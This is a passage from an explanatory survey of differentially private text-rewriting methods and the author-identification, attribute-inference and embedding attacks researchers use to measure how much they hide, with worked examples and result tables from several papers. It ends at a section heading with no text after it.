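# Author-identification and embedding attacks on privatised text, and what they measure

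## What privatised text is and what an attacker tries to recover

Privatised text is text that a rewriting method has altered to make it hard for readers to tell who wrote the original or to learn the private facts in it. The alterations are usually partly random. Product reviews, medical notes, emails and questions to a chatbot might all be privatised, because other people have good reasons to read or analyse them and their authors may have good reasons to stay unknown. Researchers test a rewriting method by attacking it with programs that try to recover what it should have hidden, and they count how often the programs succeed.

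*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) applies six rewriting methods to a review from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. The review begins "I had previously used and bought from Boilerjuice, so it had on record", and later mentions the writer's user name and email address. The paper runs the methods at several settings of a parameter called ε (epsilon), where a smaller value means stronger protection. The rewrites from three of the methods begin as follows.

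| Rewriting method | Output at ε = 1000 | Output at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-MLM, which replaces the words one at a time | "I had normally purchased and purchased from The, so it had on record" | "† had congregation given and pro from Bell, so it had on inventor" |
| DP-BART, which adds noise to a numerical summary of the sentence | "Quote from Boiler Room", then an unrelated remark | nothing at all |
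| DP-Prompt, which has a language model paraphrase the text | the original review, word for word | "retail steel supplies biography replenish tested council Smith", among other stray words |

The same ε does not give the same protection with every method. At ε = 1000, DP-Prompt hid nothing, while DP-BART kept only the word "Boiler". Poor readability is also no evidence of privacy. The DP-MLM output at ε = 10 is close to unreadable, but it keeps the phrase "so it had on" in its original place, and anyone with the original review could quickly match the two.

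### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting only the company's name and the contact details is not enough to hide who wrote the text, because people express the same meaning differently, and each does so fairly consistently. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, uses habits of word choice, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. Much of the signal comes from function words such as "is" and "that", which carry little meaning and which people rarely think to redact.

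In *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, Wang (2023) imagines a company that wants to identify an employee who posted an anonymous review. To represent the staff, he used writing samples from 17 people, each of whom had supplied about 6,500 words of their own prose. He held back one sample as the "anonymous" post and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes, on the function-word frequencies in the rest. The classifier ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. When Wang translated the post into German and back into English, which changed a handful of words, the true author dropped to third place. This is only one document, and a probability of 0.18 does not prove authorship, but the company could use the ranking to decide whom to investigate first.

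Topic also helps identify authors, because people return to the same subjects, and a change of topic can make a defence look more effective than it is. In a 2012 experiment by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, people tried to disguise their style, and attribution accuracy fell to around chance. The experiment had no control group, so part of the fall may have come from the change of topic between the writers' older prose and the test essays. Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated the experiment with new participants and a control group in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026). With ten candidate authors, their classifier picked the right one for 37% of undisguised essays, 22% of essays imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, and 14% of essays whose writers had just tried to write differently. The disguises still reduced attribution accuracy, but less than the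 original figures suggested.

Databases have the same weakness as prose. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought a voter list for 20 dollars, matched it to the health records on sex, postcode and date of birth, and found the governor's medical record. The paper attributes the failure to the lack of a precise statement of which attacks the release should withstand, and differential privacy provides such a statement.

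### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure. Let M be the procedure, let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S],

where exp(ε) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. In words, ε bounds how many times likelier any result can become when one person's record changes. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the record makes almost no difference to what comes out. At ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. As Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress, the inequality concerns the procedure alone and makes no assumption about what else an attacker has read, which is why a list of voters does not weaken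 it. It is also a bound on the worst case. The ε that a method states, its nominal ε, is a ceiling on the leakage, and the actual leakage may lie far below it.

This version needs a trusted curator who holds everybody's data and randomises only what leaves the building. Someone about to post a review has no curator. Local differential privacy (LDP) covers that situation: each person randomises their own text before anyone else sees it. For any two texts x and x′, and any output z,

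Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) = z].

Some methods, among them those that use Gaussian noise, satisfy a slightly looser form with a small constant δ added on the right-hand side.

The phrase "any two texts" makes this a very strong requirement. If the Boilerjuice review can produce a given output, a recipe for onion soup must be able to produce it too, with a probability that differs by no more than the permitted factor. But a useful rewrite of the review has to resemble the review more than the recipe. At small ε these requirements conflict, which leads to the stray words and the empty output in the right-hand column of the table. At ε = 1000 the permitted factor is a number with 435 digits. A procedure that nearly always returns its input unchanged can stay within that factor, so DP-Prompt's verbatim copy does not violate the guarantee.

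Metric differential privacy relaxes the demand by letting protection fade with distance:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = z].

Here d(x, x′) is a distance between the two inputs. For words it is usually the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that similar ones lie close together. With ε = 2, two near-synonyms at distance 0.5 get a factor of exp(1), or 2.7, and an observer can hardly tell which of them the writer used. Two unrelated words at distance 5 get exp(10), or 22,000. Metric DP thus hides the exact word much better than it hides the general subject. The meaning of ε also depends on the scale of the distance. Doubling all the distances doubles the exponent and weakens the protection at the same ε, so a metric ε of 10 and a local ε of 10 are not comparable. According to Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025),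 in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, the metric form, applied locally, has become the usual one for word-by-word methods.

### Adding up the budget, and what happens afterwards

Someone who wants to release a whole review needs a guarantee that covers all of its words, and composition derives one from the guarantees for single words. If one randomised step satisfies DP with ε₁ and another with ε₂, releasing both results satisfies DP with ε₁ + ε₂. When a method randomises each word independently, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities for the single words. If each of those can change by a factor of at most exp(ε), the product for n words can change by a factor of at most exp(nε), so the whole document satisfies DP with nε.

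The Yelp reviews that Meisenbacher and colleagues used average about 209 words, so an ε of 1 per word looks respectable but adds up to roughly 209 for an average review. This total is an upper bound. Two texts that differ in a single word are still only ε apart, and the full nε applies only to texts that differ in every word. A method that swaps words one for one also leaves the number of words unchanged, so the output reveals the length of the original, and the composed guarantee covers only pairs of texts of equal length.

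Composition accounts for some of the disagreement in the table. DP-BART states its ε for the whole sentence, while DP-MLM and DP-Prompt state theirs per token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a 22-word review, DP-MLM's ε of 10 therefore adds up to about 220. Li and colleagues warn that converting between per-token and per-sentence ε gives loose bounds, and prefer to measure. Meisenbacher and colleagues give every document in a collection the same total ε and divide it by the number of words in each. Every text then has the same nominal guarantee, but the words of long texts get much more noise than those of short ones.

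The other property is post-processing. If M satisfies DP with a given ε, so does f(M(x)) for any function f that has no access to the original text. This is because each result of f corresponds to a set of outputs of M, and the inequality holds for every such set. A company can therefore correct the grammar of a privatised review, or have a language model rewrite it in readable English, without using any more of the budget.

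An attacker's program is also such a function f, so no attack can weaken a differential privacy guarantee, however much computing power or background knowledge the attacker has. Saying that an attack "breaks" DP is therefore imprecise at best. A successful attack can show that the leakage allowed by ε actually occurs, or that the guarantee covers something other than what the writer cared about. It may also expose a mistake in the proof or the code.

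### Three families of rewriting method

The oldest family of methods replaces words one by one. Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations, also called Madlib, adds random noise to a word's embedding and releases the nearest word in the vocabulary. When the noise is small, that is often the original word. Other methods, such as SanText, add no noise to the embedding and instead draw a replacement from a list of candidates using the exponential mechanism, which gives candidate v a probability proportional to exp(ε · u(x, v) / 2Δu). The score u(x, v) measures how well v would replace x, and Δu is the most that any candidate's score can change when the input changes. A large ε makes the best substitutes much more likely to be drawn, while a small ε makes all the candidates almost equally likely. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen,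 2023) gives an example from a restaurant review, in which Madlib at ε = 8 changed "Went for a casual happy hour and thoroughly enjoyed my" to "stayed over a casual happy hour move thoroughly celebrated my". Six of the ten words survived, each in its original place. Because Madlib treats each word in isolation, the words around a replaced word remain as clues to what it was. DP-MLM takes its candidates from a language model that has processed the surrounding sentence, which improves sense and grammar, but it also works through the text one position at a time.

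A second approach adds noise to the sentence as a whole rather than to single words. A neural network called an encoder turns the sentence into one embedding. The method then clips the embedding, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length, so that no two embeddings can be further apart than a known maximum. That maximum and ε together determine how much Laplace or Gaussian noise the method must add. Finally, a second network, the decoder, turns the noisy embedding back into words. ADePT and DP-BART both work like this. Decoding is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but when noise has pushed an embedding far from any real sentence, the decoder tends to produce fragments, stock phrases or nothing. Some methods in this family leave out the decoder and release the noisy embedding itself, which people cannot read but which is enough for a company that only wants to train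 a classifier.

Paraphrasing with a language model is the newest of the three. DP-Prompt, the method of Utpala, Hooker and Chen, prompts a language model to paraphrase the private text. The model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. DP-Prompt clips these scores to a fixed range, divides them by the temperature, converts them to probabilities and samples the next token from them. This is the exponential mechanism again, with the model's scores as u. The private text can influence the output only through the scores. Clipping limits how much it can change each score, and a high temperature shrinks the differences that remain. The privacy budget grows with the number of tokens generated and falls as the temperature rises.

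Such a paraphrase can reorder and merge sentences. In the restaurant review, the complaint about mobile reception comes near the end, but the version ChatGPT produced under DP-Prompt opens with it. The seared tuna and the price of the club soda are still in that version. This kind of rewriting changes the style and largely keeps the facts, so it suits an author who fears being recognised by style but does little to protect secrets in the content.

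Some rewriting methods fit none of these descriptions. DP-ST, for instance, extracts subject-verb-object statements, swaps them for similar ones from a public collection, and has a language model turn the results into prose. Round-trip translation, and rewriting by a language model without controlled randomness, carry no formal guarantee.

### What the attacker wants, knows and sees

An attack on privatised text can have any of three goals. In author identification, the attacker has other writing by each of a set of candidates and tries to determine which of them wrote the text. If the true author may not be among the candidates, a researcher can instead ask whether a particular person wrote it, which Wang calls verification. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to predict a private fact about the author, such as gender or age, which may be sensitive in itself or may only narrow the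 list of possible authors. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the original words.

A rewriting method that blocks one of the attacker's goals may not block the others. A fluent paraphrase of a post about depression may hide who wrote it but still reveal that the writer is depressed. Replacing the post with half-random words may conceal the illness but keep a distinctive use of commas that helps identify the writer. A claim that a rewriting method "protects privacy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what information the method protects.

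Attackers also differ in what they know about the privatisation method. A static attacker trains a classifier on original texts and applies it to privatised ones. An adaptive attacker knows the target's rewriting method and its ε, and privatises the training texts in the same way, so that the classifier learns which traces of an author survive rewriting. In the experiments of Meisenbacher and colleagues, both attackers train on 90% of a collection and attack the privatised versions of the remaining 10%.

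A static attack can fail because privatised text looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data, even when every trace of the author is still present. Such a failure shows that the attacker was badly prepared, and an attacker can easily prepare better because most privatisation methods are published with their code. The guarantee of differential privacy does not depend on keeping the method secret either. It is therefore fair to treat a defence as weak if it holds only against static attackers.

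Attackers also differ in whether their model takes the words themselves as input (text access) or only the words' embeddings (embedding access). An attacker uses embeddings either because the rewriting method released nothing else or because the attacker chose to convert the text. Utpala and colleagues combine the two distinctions to define four attackers. Those with text access fine-tune BERT, a language model that processes words in context, and those with embedding access train a small neural network on sentence embeddings.

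### Three meanings of "embedding attack"

The literature uses the phrase "embedding attack" for procedures that have little in common beyond the use of embeddings.

One attack trains a classifier on embeddings instead of words, as with the small network of Utpala and colleagues. The attacker needs labelled writing by each candidate, and the classifier outputs a name or a label such as "female".

Nearest-neighbour matching requires no training. The attacker already has a set of possible originals, embeds them and the privatised text, and picks the candidate whose embedding is closest. Li and colleagues do this with an off-the-shelf embedding model and, in their main experiments, two candidates, the true source and a distractor. A correct match links two documents, but the attacker can identify the author only by knowing who wrote the original, and recovers no words they did not already have.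 High accuracy shows that enough meaning survived to tell one source from another, which is less worrying when the candidates are two reviews on unrelated subjects than when they are ten thousand reviews of the same restaurant.

Inversion tries to recover text from its embedding. The attacker has the embedding but no list of originals, and uses a trained model or a search through possible sentences to produce words with a similar embedding. Inversion is the hardest of the three attacks to carry out, but it can also do the most damage, since it can expose a sentence that no outsider had ever seen. A result for one attack should not be treated as a result for another, because a rewriting method may defeat inversion completely and still leave its outputs easy to match.

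### Reading a score

When candidates have written similar amounts, accuracy, the share of texts for which the attacker gives the right answer, is a sensible measure. When they have not, researchers usually report F1. For a single author, precision is the share of the attacker's attributions to that author that are correct, and recall is the share of the author's texts that the attacker finds. F1 combines them:

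F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and papers often report it as a percentage. It is high only when both of its parts are high, so an attacker cannot score well by attributing every text to one person.

With several authors, F1 can be averaged in different ways. Macro-F1 computes a score for each author and takes the unweighted mean, so a rare author counts as much as a prolific one. Micro-F1, which Meisenbacher and colleagues use, pools the decisions for all authors and computes a single score. If every text has one author and the attacker always names one, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each wrong answer counts once as a false attribution and once as a miss.

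These scores mean little without the chance level, which is the score of an attacker who ignores the text. Random guessing among k candidates is right one time in k, but when some candidates wrote more than others, an attacker can do better by always naming the most prolific. Meisenbacher and colleagues use 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, one of whom wrote 3,023. Random guessing gets 10% of them right, and always naming that person gets 17.5%. The second strategy scores only about 3% in macro-F1, because its score for each of the other nine authors is zero. Their collection of posts from a mental health forum is more uneven. One of its 50 writers wrote 115 of the 709 posts, so random guessing gets 2% right and always naming that writer gets 16%. In a small test set, either figure can shift by several points. A micro-F1 of 20% would therefore be barely better than ignoring the text for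 the Yelp reviews, but two and a half times the chance level for the same researchers' collection of emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron, where the busiest sender wrote about 8% of the messages.

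## Four attackers against one paraphrasing method: the DP-Prompt experiment

In 2023 Utpala and colleagues ran four attackers against DP-Prompt, the paraphrasing method they were proposing, and against six older methods. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum had already compared static and adaptive attackers in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), objecting that researchers almost always tested rewriting methods with static ones. Utpala and colleagues added the split between attackers with access to text and those with access to embeddings. Later evaluations of rewriting methods, such as *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) and *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026), routinely use both static and adaptive attackers.

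### How DP-Prompt writes a paraphrase

DP-Prompt, as described earlier, samples a paraphrase token by token from a language model's clipped scores. Its prompt for open models consists of the word "Document", the private text, and the line "Paraphrase of the document:". If u_j is the clipped score of token j and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

p_j = exp(u_j / T) / Σ_k exp(u_k / T),

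where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. DP-Prompt stops after a set number of tokens.

Suppose the model gives "delicious" a score of 5 and "tasty" a score of 2. At T = 1, "delicious" is exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as "tasty" to come next. At T = 1.5 the ratio falls to 7.4, and at T = 2 to 4.5. A higher temperature also makes the thousands of tokens that fit the sentence badly more likely, so paraphrases at high temperatures drift into nonsense.

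Text-generation software often chooses from only the 40 best-scoring tokens at each step, which keeps the prose readable. DP-Prompt cannot do this and remain differentially private. A token outside the top 40 for one review would have probability zero, while another review might well produce it, and no finite ε can bound the ratio between those probabilities. The shortcut also helps attackers. When Utpala and colleagues restricted StableLM-Tuned, an open model with seven billion parameters, to 40 tokens at T = 1.75, one adaptive attacker's F1 on film reviews rose from 0.14 to 0.39.

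The idea of treating temperature sampling as a privacy mechanism came from Mattern and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to paraphrase by training it on pairs of sentences in which one implies the other. DP-Prompt needs no such training because newer models can paraphrase on request, and their paraphrases are much better. When Utpala and colleagues built a larger GPT-2 paraphraser, it reduced a long restaurant review to a single sentence about phone reception, ending "so I have to use the view to be concerned", which protects the reviewer mainly by discarding the review's content.

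The main results for DP-Prompt come from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5). To use it, a reviewer must first send the original text to OpenAI, and Utpala and colleagues concede that this defeats the purpose of local privacy. They present the ChatGPT runs as evidence of what a capable model can do, and they also test six open models that a person could run at home. OpenAI did not provide ChatGPT's token scores, so the ChatGPT runs omitted the clipping on which the formal budget depends.

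### Building the four attackers

The experiment used 15,000 film reviews from IMDB and 17,336 business reviews from Yelp. Each collection had ten authors, and an attacker had to decide which of them had written a given review. The author-identification scores are macro-F1, so random guessing among ten equally prolific authors gets 0.10.

For the attackers with embedding access, an off-the-shelf model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turned each review into a list of 768 numbers. A three-layer neural network then learned to predict the author from these numbers. The embedding model was not trained further, so the network could use only the information those numbers preserved.

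The attackers with text access fine-tuned BERT on the reviews for three passes through the training set. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so it can learn whatever distinguishes these ten people, including small habits of phrasing and punctuation. This version of BERT is case-sensitive, so it can also use habits of capitalisation, such as typing in capitals when angry, to identify an author.

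To use the adaptive attacks outside a laboratory, an attacker would need other reviews by the ten candidates and a way to run DP-Prompt at the same temperature. Neither is hard to get when the candidates post publicly under their own accounts.

The formal definition of the four attackers appears to swap the inputs of the two static attackers by mistake. It gives the one with embedding access the original documents and the one with text access the original embeddings. The training details in the appendix match the attackers' names, with the small network trained on embeddings and BERT on text.

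Utpala and colleagues compared the methods by attack scores because their ε values are not comparable. Of the six older methods, three replace single words under metric differential privacy, two release noisy embeddings with a sentence-level guarantee, and one, the GPT-2 paraphraser, has a document-level guarantee. For each method and setting, they plotted the attacker's F1 against the F1 of a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive or negative. A good method lowers the attacker's F1 without lowering the classifier's.

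### What the attackers recovered

All four attackers did very well on the original reviews. The table gives the drops in score that Utpala and colleagues report after ChatGPT rewrote the reviews, with the approximate remaining score in brackets.

| Reviews and access | F1 on original text | Static attacker after rewriting | Adaptive attacker after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, embeddings | 0.93 | down 46% (0.50) | down 25% (0.70) |
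| Yelp, embeddings | 0.86 | down 53% (0.40) | down 29% (0.61) |
| IMDB, text | 0.99 | down 54% (0.46) | down 10% (0.89) |
| Yelp, text | 0.97 | down 73% (0.26) | down 24% (0.74) |

The bracketed scores are calculated by taking each fall as a share of the original score. Utpala and colleagues do not specify whether they mean that or percentage points, but the difference is small because the original scores are close to 1. If they mean points, the static embedding attacker's score on Yelp fell to 0.33 instead of 0.40, and the other scores change by less. Their abstract also gives 26% where the body gives 25%, presumably because of rounding.

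Every attacker stayed well above chance. The abstract leads with the two drops in score for attackers with embedding access on IMDB, but the adaptive attacker with text access matters more to someone deciding whether to trust DP-Prompt. That attacker still scored about 0.89 on IMDB, so a film reviewer trying to hide among ten known reviewers would usually have failed. The attacker scored lower on Yelp, at about 0.74, but most reviewers there would have failed too. ChatGPT rewrote each collection only once at each temperature, so the experiment does not measure how much these figures vary between runs.

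The sentiment score did not fall at all, which is the strongest part of the case for DP-Prompt, since the older methods preserved less sentiment at the same level of attack success. But sentiment is easy to preserve. One reviewer in the paper's examples complains about a garage that wanted to do $1,300 to $1,400 worth of repairs, which a dealer had called unnecessary. ChatGPT's paraphrase at T = 1.0 leaves out the sum. The one at T = 1.75 wrongly turns the customer into a third person who "had planned on spending" the money. The one at T = 2.0 says that "my oil change was nowhere caplow and overall tidy professionalism". All of these versions are recognisably negative, so a sentiment classifier would not detect that they lose or distort what the garage wanted to charge.

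### What the attacker's representation leaves out

On the original IMDB reviews, BERT led the embedding attacker by only 0.06. After DP-Prompt rewrote the reviews, the gap between these two adaptive attackers was about 0.19. DP-Prompt removed a quarter of the embedding attacker's success but only a tenth of BERT's, so a researcher who had run only the embedding attack would have overestimated the protection. The likely reason for the difference is that developers train sentence-embedding models to give texts with the same meaning similar embeddings, whatever their wording. An embedding therefore discards part of the evidence before the attack begins.

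Utpala and colleagues conclude that attackers with text access are more powerful. Their figures support this for the original reviews and for the adaptive attackers, but show the opposite for the static ones. After rewriting, the static BERT attacker scored about 0.26 on Yelp, against 0.40 for the static embedding attacker, and was slightly behind on IMDB as well. This makes sense because a paraphrase changes the wording BERT had learned to use to tell the authors apart, but keeps the meaning. Its embedding therefore stays close to that of the original, and the embedding classifier still receives inputs similar to its training data. Of the four attackers, static BERT makes DP-Prompt look most effective and adaptive BERT makes it look least effective, although both use the same model.

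The adaptive BERT attacker may have recognised authors by style that survived the paraphrasing, or by content, since someone who reviews mostly horror films still does so in paraphrase. It is hard to tell which, because the experiment did not control for topic and DP-Prompt does not try to hide it. The distinction is little comfort to an author at risk of exposure, but it matters to anyone trying to improve the method, because better paraphrasing would still leave the topic visible.

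Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2018) had already encountered both problems in *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing*. Their method reduces a document to a bag of words, a list of its words without their order, and drops function words. It then uses a noisy embedding to replace each remaining word, as Madlib does. They aimed to hide the author and keep the topic. They tested the method on fan fiction, stories by amateurs about characters from published books, because many people write about the same few books. Half the test authors wrote about Harry Potter and half about *Twilight*.

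Two attackers tried to match altered snippets to the authors' known writing. One used word embeddings and chose the author whose known text was nearest to the snippet. The other counted character n-grams, short runs of letters that reflect spelling and word forms. For example, "color" contains the three-letter runs "col", "olo" and "lor", while "colour" contains "col", "olo", "lou" and "our". The table shows how many authors each attacker named correctly. Random guessing would get one right in either group.

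| Setting | 20 authors, embeddings | 20 authors, character n-grams | 50 authors, embeddings | 50 authors, character n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 12 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| ε = 30 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 29 |
| ε = 20 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
| ε = 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Judged by the embedding attacker alone, the method gives perfect protection at ε = 10, but the other attacker could still name more than half of the smaller group. The groups are small, so a difference of one or two authors means nothing, but 0 against 11 is too large a difference to be chance. The embedding attacker measured distances in the same space where the method had added its noise, so the noise directly affected the evidence this attacker used.

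Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the second attacker partly relied on characters' names. Many of these names were missing from their word embeddings, so the method left them unchanged, and an author who always writes about Severus Snape remains easy to identify. That would leak topic more than style. The formal guarantee did not rule out such a leak. In their example of two four-word texts, ε = 1/16 allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 2. At ε = 10, the same formula allows a 49-digit factor.

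### When a static attacker fails

The results for static and adaptive attackers differ most clearly on the open models in the DP-Prompt experiment. These are the scores for StableLM-Tuned on IMDB, with embedding access and without clipping. The sentiment classifier in the last column was also trained on rewritten reviews, and would score about 0.5 by guessing.

| Temperature | Static author F1 | Adaptive author F1 | Sentiment F1 |
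|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 1.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the static attacker did worse than random guessing. Rewriting a text cannot make it less informative than no text at all, so the classifier must be responsible for the low score. An attacker who names the same person every time gets a macro-F1 of about 0.02, and the static scores at the bottom of the table are close to that. The classifier was probably assigning almost every strange-looking review to the same one or two authors.

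The adaptive attacker's accuracy fell close to chance only when the sentiment classifier's did too. At T = 1.5, StableLM hid the reviews' authors much better than ChatGPT did, but it also destroyed most of the reviews' content. Temperature is a poor measure of privacy, because the same T has very different effects on different models.

Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Just Rewrite It Again*, attribute the adaptive attacker's advantage to the match between training texts and targets. Rewriting makes the targets less like the originals, and only the adaptive attacker trains on texts that have also been rewritten.

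*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) measures how far they move. Arnold rewrote 9,691 web documents, ranging from personal blogs to legal terms, and counted 67 grammatical features before and after. He used two methods, DP-MLM and a GPT-2 paraphraser like the one Mattern and colleagues built, at values of ε from 10 to 250. Both methods stripped out personal pronouns, direct questions, and words for place and time. The paraphraser used conjunctions such as "since" and "whereas" up to about two and a half times as often as the human writers did. Chatty or argumentative texts came out sounding like neutral reports, though this effect was about half as strong with DP-MLM.

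A larger ε brought the style of DP-MLM's output closer to that of the originals. The paraphraser's output stopped getting closer beyond a certain point, however large ε was. Arnold attributes this to GPT-2 having learned the style of the paraphrases in its training data and kept to it. If he is right, part of the change in style does not come from the privacy noise, and would confuse a static attacker even if the method offered no privacy.

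A shift of this kind need not remove the differences between authors. Suppose one reviewer uses 40 first-person pronouns per thousand words and another uses 10, and rewriting halves these rates to 20 and 5. A classifier trained on the originals might have set its threshold at 25, so it would attribute all the rewritten reviews to the second reviewer. A classifier trained on rewritten reviews would set its threshold at about 12 and tell the two apart as easily as before. Real rewriting is less regular, and its randomness does make the authors harder to tell apart, but the static attacker's failure doesn't measure how much harder.

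Arnold's figures do not settle the question either, because they are averages over thousands of documents and he ran no authorship attack. He leaves open whether style must be flattened in this way to keep an author from being recognised. He also did not test DP-Prompt, and the style of ChatGPT's output may well be quite unlike that of a fine-tuned GPT-2.

A static attacker's low score sometimes does mean that the signal has gone. Mattern and colleagues evaluated their own paraphraser with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. At a temperature of 1, their static attacker scored 0.22 on IMDB reviews and their adaptive attacker 0.64, so most of the signal that the static attacker missed was still in the text. On Yelp reviews both attackers scored 0.37, down from 0.80 on the originals. Retraining gained nothing there, which suggests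 that the paraphraser had removed much of the evidence that BERT could use. The static scores alone would have wrongly ranked the IMDB reviews as safer than the Yelp reviews.

### Deep-Candidate and its random score

In the DP-Prompt experiment, the static attacker did worst against Deep-Candidate, one of the two older methods that release an embedding instead of a text, where it did no better than random guessing. The way Deep-Candidate works explains why this result should not be taken as perfect privacy.

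Meehan, Mrini and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings*, wanted a guarantee that people could understand. Under this guarantee, replacing any one sentence of a document with any other sentence changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most exp(ε). Adding noise to the document's embedding is a poor way to achieve this because the necessary noise grows with the embedding's dimension, which is 768. In their tests, the result was barely better than guessing.

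Deep-Candidate instead releases the embedding of somebody else's document. It starts from 5,000 public documents of the same kind, such as other film reviews, each represented by the average of its sentence embeddings. It then embeds the private document's sentences in the same space and looks for a public candidate that lies among them. It measures this by Tukey depth, which is the smallest number of private sentences that any flat surface through the candidate leaves on one side. The depth ranges from 0 for a candidate off to one side to at most half the number of sentences for one in the very middle.

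Changing one sentence can change a candidate's depth by at most 1. Deep-Candidate can therefore use the exponential mechanism with depth as the score, choosing a candidate of depth j with probability proportional to exp(εj / 2). Suppose ε = 10, and five of the 5,000 candidates have depth 2 while the rest have depth 0. Each of the five gets a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, and each of the others gets a weight of 1. The method then picks one of the five about 96% of the time.

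This is useful only if some candidates are deep and the deep ones resemble the private document. With ordinary sentence embeddings, documents can lie so close together that many irrelevant ones are deep. Meehan and colleagues therefore train an extra network, the recoder, on public text. It moves the embeddings so that similar documents stay together and different groups end up far apart.

The recoder defeated the static attackers because they had learned where each author's reviews lie among ordinary embeddings, and Deep-Candidate's output arranges embeddings differently. Utpala and colleagues attribute the random scores to this shift. An adaptive attacker trains on recoded embeddings, so the new arrangement does not hinder it.

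Meehan and colleagues' results show that the embeddings still carry information, though they did not test author identification. Classifiers trained on recoded embeddings could predict the topic of a book review or newsgroup post, and the sentiment of a film review, from Deep-Candidate's output. Once ε passed 25, they performed only about 10 to 15% worse than classifiers used without privacy protection. Since people return to the same topics, some of that information would help an attacker identify them.

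The guarantee permits this because it protects what is unique to one sentence and weakens as more sentences change. If two documents differ in ten sentences, the bound between them is 10ε. Meehan and colleagues count this as a strength, because an opinion that runs through a whole review can survive in the embedding while a secret in one sentence does not. An author's habits also run through the whole review, so they can survive too.

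## Identifying authors after word-by-word replacement

Word-by-word replacement changes words in place, so the output has as many words as the original and usually the same punctuation, whereas a paraphrase can reorder and merge sentences. In 2025 Meisenbacher and colleagues measured how well attackers could still identify the author after word-by-word replacement. They ran static and adaptive attacks against four replacement methods on the Yelp reviews, Enron emails and mental health posts described earlier. Then they asked a language model to undo the replacements and ran the attacks again.

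### How the four methods choose a word

Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, designed SanText to draw each replacement directly from a vocabulary. For a word x, it picks y with probability

Pr[M(x) = y] = C_x · exp(−½ ε · d(x, y)),

where d(x, y) is the distance between the two words' embeddings and C_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. Switching from x to another word x′ changes each exponential by a factor of at most exp(½ ε · d(x, x′)), and changes C_x by at most the same factor. Multiplied together, these give the bound that metric DP requires.

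The original word is at distance 0 from itself, so its weight is 1, the largest of any candidate. It can still be unlikely to be chosen because there are so many other candidates. Suppose the vocabulary contains 14,000 other words, all at distance 5. At ε = 2 each of them has a weight of about 0.0067 and their combined weight is about 94, so the mechanism keeps the original word about once in 95 draws. At ε = 3 their combined weight is below 8, and the mechanism keeps the original word about once in nine draws.

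Meisenbacher and colleagues attacked SanText+, an improved version that treats only the rarer words as sensitive. Yue and colleagues defined these as the least frequent 90% of the vocabulary. SanText+ draws a replacement for every sensitive word but leaves a random share of common words unchanged, 70% in their main comparison. Replacements come only from the sensitive list, so any common word in the output must be original. In one of Yue and colleagues' collections, about 98% of stop words, such as "the" and "an", counted as common, and these are largely the function words that stylometry relies on. Yue and colleagues expected their guarantee to hinder authorship attribution too, but the only attack they tried was guessing the original words.

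One Yelp review begins "I had a basic (el cheapo) oil change over my lunch break". SanText at ε = 1 turned this into "i had a basic toddler el cheapo) scant change cussing my lunch break".

Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations (CMP, or Madlib) adds noise to a word's embedding and releases the word nearest to the result. Words with few close neighbours often stay unchanged. The Mahalanobis method uses the Mahalanobis distance to reshape the noise so that such words are more likely to change. 1-Diffractor arranges the vocabulary in one-dimensional lists and replaces each word with one a random number of places away in a list.

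For each method, Meisenbacher and colleagues chose three base values of ε per word from the range its inventors had tested. They multiplied each base value by the average text length in a collection to get a total ε, which was the same for every text. With a base of 1, a Yelp review of 52 words gets an ε of 4 per word, and one of 832 words gets 0.25. For SanText, they also tried giving every word of every review the same ε. This hardly changed the results of the attacks on Yelp, where the static attacker scored about 42 to 46 and the adaptive attacker about 83 to 86 under both arrangements.

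### What the attackers recovered from reviews and emails

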